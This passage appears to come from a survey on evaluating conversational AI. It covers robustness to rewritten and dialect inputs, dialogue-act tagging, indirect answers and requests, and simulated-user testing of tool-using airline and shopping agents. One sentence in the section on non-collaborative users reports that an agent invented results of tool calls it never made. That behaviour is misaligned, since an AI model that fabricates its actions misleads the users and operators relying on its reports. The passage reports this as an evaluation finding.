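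A second experiment asked the models for a diagnosis in 1,333 cases written by clinicians, some of them turned into conversations with a simulated patient. It left out the uncertain and colourful versions because the texts were not in a patient's voice. Each of the seven remaining rewrites lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. On average, accuracy fell by 7.6 points in the longer conversations and 7.5 points on the plain case descriptions, so the results do not support the researchers' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem.

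These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to current assistants. Some of the changed advice for the colourful and uncertain versions may not be a mistake, because a doctor might reasonably react differently to a patient who *thinks* she has a rash.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students and four language models the same questions about original and rewritten cases. The mutual information between answers to the two versions was higher for the students than for the models, and the researchers conclude that gender and style influence models more than people.

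Mutual information is a poor measure for this comparison because it cannot exceed the uncertainty in the answers, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that recommends it in 2% of cases can score at most 0.14 bits, even if no rewrite changes its answer, while people who recommend it in half the cases can score up to 1 bit. The students may therefore have scored higher only because their answers were more varied.

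The researchers did count changed answers when they tested changes of format. GPT-4 turned case descriptions into conversations and then into summaries, and the students' recommendations changed about 20% more than the models' did. This figure is also hard to interpret because no student saw two versions of the same case, so some changes come from disagreement between students. The researchers add that the summaries may have hidden or omitted clinical facts, in which case a changed answer could be correct.

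### Dialect in conversation

Dialect is harder to isolate because people who speak differently often talk about different things. *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding* (Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi, 2025) used transcripts from an existing collection, *MD3* (2023), of US or Indian English speakers playing a game in which one player describes a word and the other guesses it. The researchers kept only games that the guesser won, so a person had understood every conversation in the test. They then hid the answer and asked a language model to supply it.

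A rule-based program created another set of conversations by adding features of Indian English to the US ones, and GPT-4 created a further set by removing dialect from the Indian ones. The table gives the percentage of words that models without fine-tuning guessed correctly.

| Model | US | US with Indian features | Indian | Indian with dialect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
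| GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 54.0 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

All three models did much worse on the Indian conversations, and Srirag and colleagues take this as evidence that the models marginalise Indian English. But if dialect caused the whole gap, removing it from the conversations should have closed the gap. For GPT-4, removing it recovered only 0.2 of the 22 points. The researchers also report that the Indian players knew the target words less well, and their games took 6.8 turns on average, compared with 4.1 for the US players. The Indian conversations may therefore have been harder for reasons other than dialect.

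A second task supports this explanation. GPT-4 had to choose the word from a list, which makes an unfamiliar word easier to find. It scored 78.8% on the US conversations and 72.5% on the Indian ones, and removing dialect from the Indian conversations raised their score to 77.1%. These results suggest that dialect accounts for a few points of the large gap and the choice of words for most of it. The size of the dialect effect is uncertain because the Indian test set contained only 160 conversations.

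The rule-based program sometimes failed on long turns, and GPT-4 sometimes returned a summary of the conversation instead of a rewrite. The researchers dropped these failures, leaving 250 of the 311 US test conversations and 131 of the 160 Indian ones. The columns of the table therefore cover slightly different games, and neither set of rewrites is strictly paired with the originals.

Tests with parallel questions control the content better, but most do not involve conversation. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* presents more than 1,200 reasoning problems in both Standard English and African American English. Language models did markedly worse on the African American English versions, according to *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), which applies the same idea to regional forms of Vietnamese. In *EnDive*, seven language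 models scored lower on tasks rewritten in five English dialects. *DialectLLM* (2026) does cover conversation, with 3,680 dialogues in parallel versions for nine national varieties of English, but its benchmark tests whether models can identify a dialect and respond in it, not whether they can work out what the user wants.

In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found that speech models handled Japanese dialects better when the text models they were built on did too. An airline choosing a voice assistant could therefore learn something from testing the underlying text model, which is cheaper. Mizumoto and colleagues define robustness as performance on dialect divided by performance on standard speech. This ratio compares models of different ability more fairly than a plain difference does, but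 it hides changed answers just as average accuracy does, so the ten pairs above would get a perfect score of 1.

### When the rewrite is at fault

A rewrite that changes the meaning makes a correct response look like a failure. Annotators checked 1,000 of LAUG's messages of each kind and found that 97.7% of the paraphrases kept their dialogue acts. The other 2.3% could still account for almost half of BERT's 4.9-point drop on paraphrases. As systems improve, faulty paraphrases will cause a larger share of the drop, because a model that handles every valid paraphrase will lose points only on the faulty ones. For the speech-recognition set, the annotators judged whether the text sounded like the original, not whether it kept the meaning.

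Some changes that look stylistic also add content. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when a prompt included someone else's opinion in assertive wording. Adding the opinion tests whether a model defers to other people. A test of wording alone would include the opinion in both versions of the prompt and vary only how firmly the speaker expresses it.

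Rewrites can also keep the meaning but produce language that nobody uses. LAUG's random word changes include "I to want go to Cambridge", and the typing errors in the medical study include capital letters in the middle of words ("feWw"). Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertain and colourful messages may reflect the style of the model that generated them. Such messages can expose a weakness, but the failure rate on them does not show how often the system fails with users. Rewrites that look realistic carry a similar risk, since fine-tuning on the terse rewrites in *Mind the Gap* made a model worse at real messages.

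*EnDive* has one of the more careful checks. Its developers gave a language model examples that native speakers had verified, then had people rate the model's rewrites for faithfulness, fluency and formality. Average scores were at least 6.02 out of 7. They also removed rewrites that were nearly identical to the original. Removing these makes the test more sensitive but overstates the average effect of dialect, since much of what dialect speakers write hardly differs from the standard form.

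As a control, developers can have the same program reword each message without changing its style. If polite paraphrases of polite messages change 8% of the answers and terse versions change 10%, terseness explains little of the effect.

The method Liu and colleagues used to collect real speech avoids many of these problems. The airline could tell people what to ask for, such as cancelling the flight on 6 June, and let them type it in their own words, once to a stranger at a service desk and once in a hurry on a phone. Each pair would then have a known meaning and natural wording. The instructions should use a table or pictures where possible, because people tend to copy the phrasing of a written task.

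## Testing recognition of speech acts and indirect meaning

A dialogue-act tagger labels each part of a conversation with what the speaker is doing, such as asking, informing or thanking. Suppose an airline runs its support conversations through a tagger trained on telephone chats. Some of the tagger's errors will come from unfamiliar language, but others may only be disagreements about labels. If the annotators of the telephone chats called "Could you move me to Monday?" a yes-no question and the airline's annotators call it a request, the tagger's answer counts as an error even when it matches the training labels.

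### Translating between label sets

Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos (2015), in *The Influence of Context on Dialog Act Recognition*, list nine corpora that use from 12 labels, for people giving each other directions on a map, to 1,168, for conversations about tourism. Switchboard, a widely used collection of American telephone conversations, has 44. The number of labels affects the score. In earlier work that they cite, the same method correctly labelled 76.0% of Switchboard when it used 42 labels and 83.1% when it used seven. Scores on two corpora are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same labels.

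ISO 24617-2, the international standard for annotating dialogue acts, offers a common set of labels. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos (2020) describe the standard's parts in *Automatic Recognition of the General-Purpose Communicative Functions*. An annotator might apply it to a passenger who says, "Okay, thanks. Could you move me to Monday if there's a seat?"

1. Split the turn into functional segments, which are stretches that each do something. This turn has three: "Okay", "thanks" and the question about Monday.
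2. Assign each segment to one of nine dimensions, or aspects of the conversation. "Okay" gives feedback on what the agent said, "thanks" meets a social obligation, and the question concerns the task.
3. Choose a communicative function, which is the standard's term for a dialogue act. The general functions form a hierarchy, and the annotator goes only as far down as the evidence allows. The question about Monday is a directive and, more exactly, a request.
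4. Add links and qualifiers. "Okay" refers back to the agent's last turn, and "if there's a seat" makes the request conditional.

Mezza, Cervone and colleagues (2018), in *ISO-Standard Domain-Independent Dialogue Act Tagging for Conversational Agents*, used the standard to combine five older corpora. They kept only part of the standard because the older label sets make fewer distinctions. The table shows how their mapping applies to the passenger's three segments. MapTask is a corpus in which one person guides another along a route on a map.

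| Segment | Full standard | MapTask label | Switchboard label | Reduced standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | Positive feedback | Acknowledge | Acknowledge | Feedback |
| "thanks" | Thanking | None | Thanking | Thanking |
| "Could you move me to Monday…" | Request, conditional | Instruct | Yes-no question, if the annotator goes by its form | Directive |

In the last row, the Switchboard label would map to "propositional question" rather than "directive", so the disagreement would remain in the combined data. Other labels have no exact equivalent. For example, AMI, a corpus of business meetings, marks questions without recording their type. Mezza and colleagues dropped segments they could not map directly, so a test on mapped data leaves out some of the cases where definitions conflict.

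The reduced scheme also counts answers as "inform", because three of the corpora label them that way. "I have an exam tomorrow" therefore gets the same label whether the question was "Are you coming?" or "What are you doing tomorrow?" A tagger can label the act correctly without showing that the speaker has declined in reply to the first question.

### Taggers on unfamiliar conversations

Mezza and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on the combined corpora. They tested it on three datasets: DialogBank, a small collection that experts annotated with the full standard; single turns from people talking to experimental chatbots on Amazon's Alexa; and whole conversations with one of those chatbots. The table gives the percentage of task-related segments that the classifier labelled correctly.

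| Training data | DialogBank | Single chatbot turns | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five corpora | 67.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 |
| Switchboard only | 57.9 | 71.3 | 53.5 |
| AMI meetings only | 53.2 | 39.8 | 61.6 |
| None (always the commonest label) | 53.4 | 22.9 | 63.4 |

Training on all five corpora beat training on either of the two largest alone. Seven of DialogBank's 15 English dialogues come from Switchboard and MapTask, which are also in the training data, so the two chatbot columns are better evidence. On the chatbot conversations, the tagger trained only on Switchboard scored ten points lower than a program that gives every segment the same label.

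One likely reason is that strangers chatting on the telephone rarely ask each other to do anything. After mapping, Switchboard had seven directives among about 84,000 task-related segments, compared with 32 among the 142 in the chatbot conversations. But missing directives can't explain the whole loss, because they were nearly as common in the single turns (93 of 442), where training on Switchboard alone lowered the score by only three points. The tagger also used the label of the preceding turn, which the single turns lacked, and people may reply differently to a chatbot's turns than to a person's. With only 142 segments, each score in the last column is also uncertain by six to eight points either way.

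Feedback was the dimension that transferred worst to DialogBank. Mezza and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each dimension, and the feedback classifier was right 56.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the task and 78.1% for social obligations. They suggest that the training corpora lacked some kinds of feedback, such as checking whether the other person has understood. The airline should test feedback separately, because a passenger who says "okay" after "I can cancel that for you" may be agreeing to the cancellation or only showing that she heard.

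In *Towards Universal Dialogue Act Tagging for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Paul, Goel and Hakkani-Tür (2019) provide a way to estimate how much of the loss comes from labels. They matched labels that clearly meant the same thing in three collections of restaurant and film bookings. They then merged or split the labels for acts that the tagger confused, for example merging "offering one option" with "offering several".

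This second round of relabelling raised the reported average F1 on unfamiliar collections from 0.439 to 0.555. On familiar collections it rose only from 0.898 to 0.912, so having fewer labels to choose from doesn't explain most of the gain. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar data shrank by about a fifth. Differences in wording probably explain much of the remaining gap, though more label mismatches may remain. The largest gain came from treating requests for information as the same act whether the customer or the system made them.

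Paul and colleagues next applied the tagger to MultiWOZ, in which one person plays a customer and another plays an agent. It scored 0.541 on 524 turns they had labelled by hand. A new tagger, trained on the first one's labels for the unannotated conversations, scored 0.577. Training on hand-labelled turns instead required about 1,700 of them to match that score. Label definitions mattered here too, as a tagger trained directly on MultiWOZ scored 0.609 with the original labels and 0.716 after simple rules had corrected inconsistent ones. All of these scores are for the agent's turns, so they do not measure how well a tagger would recognise customers' speech acts.

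### Role-played calls and real ones

Customer-service calls are a harder test than typed bookings. For *NATCS*, Gung, Moeng and colleagues (2023) had people role-play calls or write them as if spoken. The instructions introduced complications that the researchers had found in ten real calls, such as small talk, changes of mind and callers who describe a problem without asking for anything. The resulting conversations average 60 to 72 turns, compared with 20 in SGD, a large collection built from templates.

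The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise five speech acts: stating a goal, asking for a goal, giving a detail, asking for a detail and confirming a detail. They then tested it on real calls to retail and finance companies. Precision is the share of the model's labels that were right, and recall is the share of the actual acts it found.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
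| SGD | 40.8 | 26.1 | 31.6 |
| NatCS | 64.6 | 46.8 | 54.1 |
| Real calls to other companies | 63.3 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| Real calls to the same company | 67.1 | 61.9 | 64.2 |

The target score, in the last row, is low, so real calls are difficult even for a tagger trained on them. The tagger scored 33 points below that when trained on SGD, 10 below when trained on NatCS and 5 below when trained on other companies' calls. Some of the SGD gap may again come from differences in labelling, because SGD came with its own annotations. The tagger trained on NatCS was as precise as the one trained on other companies' calls but found fewer of the acts. This suggests that real callers give details and state goals in ways that the role-players did not.

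Gung and colleagues also trained the tagger on four NatCS subjects and tested it on the fifth, holding out each subject in turn. The average F1 fell only from 85.5 to 83.7. Health fell the most, from 86.8 to 79.3, while banking and finance scored slightly higher without training data of their own. The tagger scored only 54.1 on real calls, however, so these results alone would overstate its readiness for new companies. Holding out a subject tests new vocabulary, but the held-out calls still come from people following the same kind of instructions.

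All of these taggers are old. A current language model would probably recognise more wordings, but the airline would still have to specify which utterances count as questions and which count as requests.

### Indirect answers

A friend who answers "Are you coming?" with "I have an exam tomorrow" probably means no, and we infer this the same way Grice's listener interprets "I have to work". In *I'd rather just go to bed*, Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020) collected such exchanges in a dataset called Circa. One group of crowdworkers wrote yes-no questions for ten everyday situations, such as meeting a new neighbour. A second group answered them without words like "yes" or "no", and a third judged how the person asking would understand each answer. Circa contains 34,268 question-answer pairs, each with five judgements.

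The researchers fine-tuned BERT to sort the answers into "yes", "no", "yes, on some condition" and "in the middle". Their best model classified 88.2% of answers correctly when the situation had appeared in training. When they left one situation at a time out of training, accuracy averaged 87.1%, with a low of 81.9%.

Neither figure isolates the effect of an unfamiliar situation. The models in the second test had about a third more training examples, which may have hidden some of the drop in performance. But the hardest situations, buying a flat and changing jobs, may be hard even for a model trained on them.

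Much of Circa also requires little inference. A model that saw only the answers was right 81.7% of the time, because answers such as "I would love to" suggest their meaning without the question. "I have plenty of energy" sounds positive but means "no" after "Do you need a nap?", and the answer-only model got it wrong. The meaning of "I have an exam tomorrow" also depends on the question. The airline should score such answers separately, since a high average may come mostly from the easy ones.

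The model's errors were mainly on uncertain answers. Its F-score was about 90 for each of "yes", "no" and "yes, on some condition", but 29 for "in the middle". In a version with six labels, "probably no" scored 18, and the models mostly misclassified it as a plain "no". Its rarity doesn't fully explain the low score, because "probably yes" was about as rare and scored 52. In one example, a woman is asked whether she has ever bought a romance novel and says that she prefers horror, though she may still have bought one.

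People disagree about these answers too. All five judges chose the same label for 71% of the pairs under the coarser scheme and for 49% under the finer one. An airline should still not merge "probably no" with "no", even with a current model. If the assistant asks "Will you still be flying on Friday?" and the passenger says "I have an exam that day", labeling the answer "no" might lead the assistant to cancel, while "probably no" would give it a reason to ask.

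### Indirect requests

In *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests*, Mannekote, Nam and colleagues (2024) tested whether a system can work out a detail that the user only implies. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a situation, a list of possible values and one target value, and asked for a sentence that implied the target without naming it. For example, a user who wants music on the television might say, "I usually watch Netflix on this device, can we play the song there?" Crowdworkers then marked every value that each sentence could imply.

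A dialogue state tracker based on T5 recorded the right value for 51.2% of ordinary requests from SGD but only 13.3% of the indirect ones. In a separate test, GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers on 84% of the sentences and GPT-3.5 on 73%. Mannekote and colleagues intended their requests as a test for the smaller models that companies use to save money, and do not claim that the requests are difficult for the best language models.

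The tracker's and GPT-4's scores are only loosely comparable. GPT-4 was given three worked examples and chose from a list, with the option of calling a sentence ambiguous, whereas the tracker had to fill in a record from the conversation. GPT-4 had also helped to write the sentences. The tracker's 13.3% may also be too low. The published training, validation and test sets add up to all 453 generated sentences, so the ones that crowdworkers found ambiguous apparently stayed in, and no tracker could reliably get those right.

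These requests are also indirect in a different way from "So I guess I'm not flying on Friday". The Netflix user openly asks for music and leaves the system to infer only the device, while the passenger leaves it unclear whether she is asking for anything. A system that handles the first kind well may still miss the second, so the airline needs examples of both in its tests.

### Language models and implied meaning

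Researchers have turned exchanges like those in Circa into tests for general language models. In an early attempt, *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022, revised 2023), Ruis, Khan and colleagues asked models whether an indirect reply meant yes or no. They concluded that how developers fine-tune a model affects how well it does this. The models they tested are now outdated.

Later models do better. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some leading models approach human performance on selected tests of implicature, while smaller and openly available ones often take a sentence literally or rely on superficial cues. The leading models have since had several successors, and the newest are unlikely to do worse on these tests. But a high score on one kind of test, such as interpreting yes-no replies, is not evidence that a model can tell whether a remark is a request.

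Two tests come closer to what an assistant has to do. *DRInQ* (2026) varies the context in a controlled way, which can reveal when a model has only learned the usual meaning of a phrase. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) covers cancellation, where a speaker withdraws an implied meaning, as the airline passenger does if she adds "unless you have something on Saturday".

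### From a correct reading to a correct action

Success on written multiple-choice items is weak evidence that a system will do well in live conversation, partly because each item signals that there is something to infer. Most remarks in a live chat imply no request. Suppose a system recognises 95% of indirect requests to cancel and correctly ignores 95% of other remarks. It would score 95% on a test with equal numbers of each. But if only 100 of 2,000 live remarks were requests, it would act on 95 of the requests and also on 95 of the 1,900 other remarks, so half of its cancellations would be mistakes.

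Live speech adds difficulties that written items leave out. In a 2009 study cited in Ribeiro and colleagues' 2015 article, accuracy on Switchboard fell from 76.0% with human transcripts to 59.7% with automatic ones, though speech recognition has improved greatly since then. Published scores can also overstate how well taggers would work in an assistant, which has to respond before the passenger's next turn. Ribeiro and colleagues point out in their 2020 article that many of the best taggers read the whole conversation, including later turns, before labelling any of it.

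Conversation has one advantage over a written test, which is that the system can ask. Let p be the probability that the passenger wants to cancel, C the cost of cancelling by mistake and q the cost of an extra question. Cancelling at once has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, while asking first costs q. The system should therefore cancel without asking only if

p > 1 − q/C

If a wrongful cancellation costs the passenger £200 and a question costs her £1 worth of time, p must be above 0.995 before the system should cancel without asking. Few readings of an indirect remark deserve that much confidence, but the system can still use a much less certain reading to decide what to ask. In the example above, it would ask 190 passengers whether they wanted to cancel. Half of the questions would be unnecessary, but the 95 passengers who had requested nothing would keep their seats unless the system also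 misread their answers.

The formula depends on p being realistic, and neither a softmax output nor a language model's stated confidence guarantees that. The airline can check by collecting the live remarks to which the system gave a probability of about 0.9 and seeing whether about 90% of them were really requests.

A model may also interpret a remark correctly and then fail to use the interpretation in its reply. *Implicature in Interaction* reports that people rated replies as more relevant and of higher quality when the prompt drew the model's attention to implied meaning. The models could probably infer more than their ordinary replies reflected. Higher ratings do not show that an assistant would complete more tasks, but they are a reason to judge the reply as well as the interpretation. Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues proposed such a test in 2024, in which the model responds to a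 non-literal remark.

The airline can run both tests on the same messages. It first asks the model what the passenger wants, then gives a fresh copy of the conversation to the full assistant and records whether it cancels, asks or does nothing. If the interpretation is wrong, the developers need better examples or more context. If the interpretation is right but the assistant thanks the passenger and moves on, further training on indirect requests may not help, and the developers should first check the assistant's instructions and how it decides to call the cancellation function.

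## Testing whole assistants with simulated and real users

An airline assistant can understand a passenger's message and still make the wrong booking, because it also has to ask for missing details, apply the airline's rules and call the right functions. Researchers call these functions tools, and an assistant that can use them an agent. A mistake early in the conversation can spoil everything after it, so developers can only test an agent properly by running whole conversations. Paying people to hold thousands of them is expensive, so researchers usually rely on a user simulator, a program that plays the user. Most simulators are now language models.

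### How a simulated-user test works

A test for the airline could run as follows:

1. The tester writes a goal for the simulator, for example to cancel booking K4T9 for 6 June, have the refund sent to the original card and refuse a voucher.
2. The simulator writes the passenger's messages one at a time, responding to what the agent says. The agent never sees the goal.
3. The agent replies and uses its tools, which read and change a copy of the bookings database.
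4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that a perfect agent would have left. The agent passes only if it has cancelled K4T9, refunded the card and changed nothing else.

The task success rate is the share of conversations that pass. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024, applies this method to 165 airline booking and online shopping tasks.

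The database check ignores wording, so the tester can run the same goal in several styles and compare the success rates. Unlike in a paired rewrite, the tester can't write the messages in advance, because each one depends on the agent's last reply. But in every style, the simulator must give the same information by the end of the conversation, including the booking reference, the date and the wish for a refund to the card. If a terse simulator never mentions the card, the agent fails because it lacks a fact, and the tester may wrongly blame terseness.

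*ECom-Bench* (2025) tested a GPT-4o agent on 20 shopping-support tasks, chosen because the user's manner affected them. The simulated customers were calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague, in eight combinations. The agent succeeded on 58.3% of attempts with calm, patient, clear customers and 40.0% with angry, impatient, vague ones. The share of tasks it completed on all three attempts fell from 30% to 10%, a difference of only four tasks. Averaged over the combinations, vagueness lowered the success rate by about 8 points, impatience by 6 and anger by 2. Vague customers may also have left out details that the agent needed, so some of the 8-point drop may be due to missing information.

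### Users who digress, lose patience or send fragments

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, controlled the information more carefully. Their simulator splits each goal into separate facts, and a second program records which ones the simulator has mentioned. If the simulator tries to end the conversation early, it must first state the rest. A language model then checks the transcript, and the researchers rerun any conversation with a missing fact.

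They added four kinds of difficult behaviour to an otherwise cooperative user:

- **Unavailable services.** The user makes three extra requests that the tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat on a train when the booking function has no option for seats.
- **Digression.** The user brings up personal interests unrelated to the task, and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience.** The user may become angry when the agent reports a failure or hasn't finished the task after receiving all the facts. The chance of anger rises each time, and the user stays cynical afterwards.
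- **Incomplete messages.** The user writes very short messages modelled on real ones ("Book train, 2") or sends a message before finishing it ("I want to res"). The simulator later supplies whatever the cut removed.

The table gives success rates in percent for 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ and 157 tasks from τ-bench, each run four times.

| Agent and benchmark | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
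|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MultiWOZ | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MultiWOZ | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, MultiWOZ | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, MultiWOZ | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MultiWOZ | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, τ-bench | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
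| Qwen3 235B, τ-bench | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, τ-bench | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, τ-bench | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Digression did the most harm, lowering success by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative users, compared with about 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable services and 11% for impatience. These averages give weak agents as much weight as strong ones. GPT-4.1-nano's drop from 12.0% to 6.8% counts as a 43% fall, although it is only about 5 percentage points. In absolute terms, digression lowered success by an average of 10.7 percentage points.

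Different user behaviours caused different failures. When users asked for unavailable services, several agents kept calling the functions that fetch the tools' documentation, apparently looking for a tool that did not exist. The larger Qwen3 model avoided this but more often invented the results of calls it had never made. Digressing users distracted agents from the task, and more conversations ended without a booking. Every agent apologised far more often to impatient users. These apologies used up some of the 30 steps allowed per conversation, leaving fewer for the task, and the delay could make the user angrier.

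Incomplete messages led agents to call tools with parameters that were not in the documentation. This was common on MultiWOZ, where the agent has to look up the documentation, and rare on τ-bench, where the agent's instructions include all of it. Shim and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why incomplete messages did more harm on MultiWOZ. The airline could easily check this by adding the full documentation to its assistant's instructions and repeating the test.

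The step limit also affects the size of the drops. Shim and colleagues considered 30 steps enough, but they attribute some of the weaker agents' failures to running out of steps. Such an agent might finish more tasks with a higher limit, though a real passenger might have given up by then. They also removed eight τ-bench tasks in which the right action was to transfer the user to a person, because agents transferred difficult users too readily. An airline should keep such tasks and count unnecessary transfers separately.

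GPT-4.1-mini was the clearest exception to the general decline. It lost at most 4.5 points on MultiWOZ, and impatience and incomplete messages made almost no difference on τ-bench. But GPT-4.1-mini also played the user, so the familiar style of the messages may have helped the agent. It was less robust when users combined two behaviours, with its success rate falling from 92.7% to between 76.1% and 86.0% on MultiWOZ, and from 45.5% to between 33.8% and 40.9% on τ-bench. Larger models were not always more robust, since the smaller Qwen3 model did better than the larger one when users requested unavailable services.

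An agent can look robust when its simulated users are only mildly difficult. When Shim and colleagues described the same pairs of behaviours only in the simulator's prompt, without the additional programs, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on MultiWOZ stayed between 84.6% and 92.4%. Human raters preferred the conversations from the simulator with the programs about 70% of the time. That simulator is therefore more realistic than the prompted version, but the ratings don't show how closely either one resembles real customers.

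*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) also reports sharp drops in agents' performance when simulated users become more impatient, incoherent or sceptical. In the table above, impatience did the least harm on average. The two results need not conflict, because the simulators model impatience differently, and a user who demands a faster answer poses a different problem from one who stops supplying details.

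### Requests revealed over several turns

People often start with part of a request and add the rest later. A passenger might write "I need to change a flight", then "the Lisbon one", then "to 9 June" and finally "only if it's free". Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 language models on requests like this. They took 600 complete instructions for six tasks, including programming, arithmetic and calling functions, and split each into pieces. They then presented the instructions in three ways:

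- the original instruction in one message
- all the pieces in one message, as a list
- one piece per turn, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user and choosing which piece to reveal next

The second version is a control that tests whether splitting an instruction changed its meaning or made the wording harder to understand. Scores on it averaged 95% of the original. When the pieces arrived one at a time, scores fell to 61% of the original, which is the 39% drop the paper reports. The harm therefore came almost entirely from spreading the information over several turns rather than from rewording it.

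The function-calling task is closest to what an airline's assistant does. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 60.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 83.0 | 45.5 |

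The small Llama model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when instructions came in separate pieces, although those two did much better than Llama on complete instructions. A test that used only complete requests would have ranked these models in the wrong order for users who give details gradually.

Laban and colleagues ran each version of every instruction ten times to separate two kinds of decline. They defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score across the ten runs, which is close to its best, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Revealing the pieces of an instruction one at a time lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability, to about 50 points. The models could often do the task, but not consistently, so a test that runs each conversation once may miss the problem.

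The researchers trace much of this to early guesses. Models tended to give a full answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep those assumptions even when the user contradicted them. Long replies added more assumptions, which may be why the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Repeating the user's information helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the original instructions and 59.1% when it received them one piece per turn. The lower score rose to 76.6% when a final message restated everything, and to 65.3% when every turn repeated all the earlier pieces.

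Few people reveal exactly one fact per message, but in a smaller test, splitting an instruction into only two pieces was enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini unreliable. The simulated users may also have made the task easier than real users would, because they always supplied every fact eventually and stayed on topic. All 15 models have since been superseded, so the size of the drop is a weak guide to current assistants. The control is still useful for testing them because it separates the effect of wording from that of timing.

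### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulator in τ-bench with people. They recruited 451 US adults to role-play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. The table compares the people with one of these simulators, GPT-4o.

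| Share of user messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression, such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach, as in "let's try my email instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, the agent asked for the customer's name and postcode, and for the order number if the customer had it. The human user answered "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the human took eight.

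The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose language models playing the user, up to 77.8% of the time, and less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those models' difficulty following the task instructions rather than to greater realism, so a low success rate is not evidence that a simulator is lifelike.

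The true gap may be somewhat larger than these figures. A language model screened the human conversations to remove those in which the participant played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If some of those participants were merely terse or unhelpful, the screening removed the kind of user that simulators already lack.

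Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration, and compared the results on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the simulator used even more dashes. The agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with people. This was one small test of one prompt, but it is a reason to measure a simulator again after every change to its instructions.

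A simulator may convincingly change its tone without changing what it does. For example, it may write angry messages but still patiently answer every question. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which covers 2,460 tasks and 20 model set-ups, found that neither a model's dialogue nor its general benchmark scores reveal how well it acts out an assigned personality. Testers should count actions such as refusing, repeating a request or leaving the conversation.

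### Comparing the whole range of behaviour

A simulator can match real users on averages, such as the share of polite messages, and still miss whole types of user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues therefore compared 24 simulators with real users across the range of their behaviour in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026). They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had each simulator pursue the same goals as the real users. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background, responded and wrote. The researchers turned these descriptions into vectors, grouped them into 500 clusters and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of real and simulated users across the clusters.

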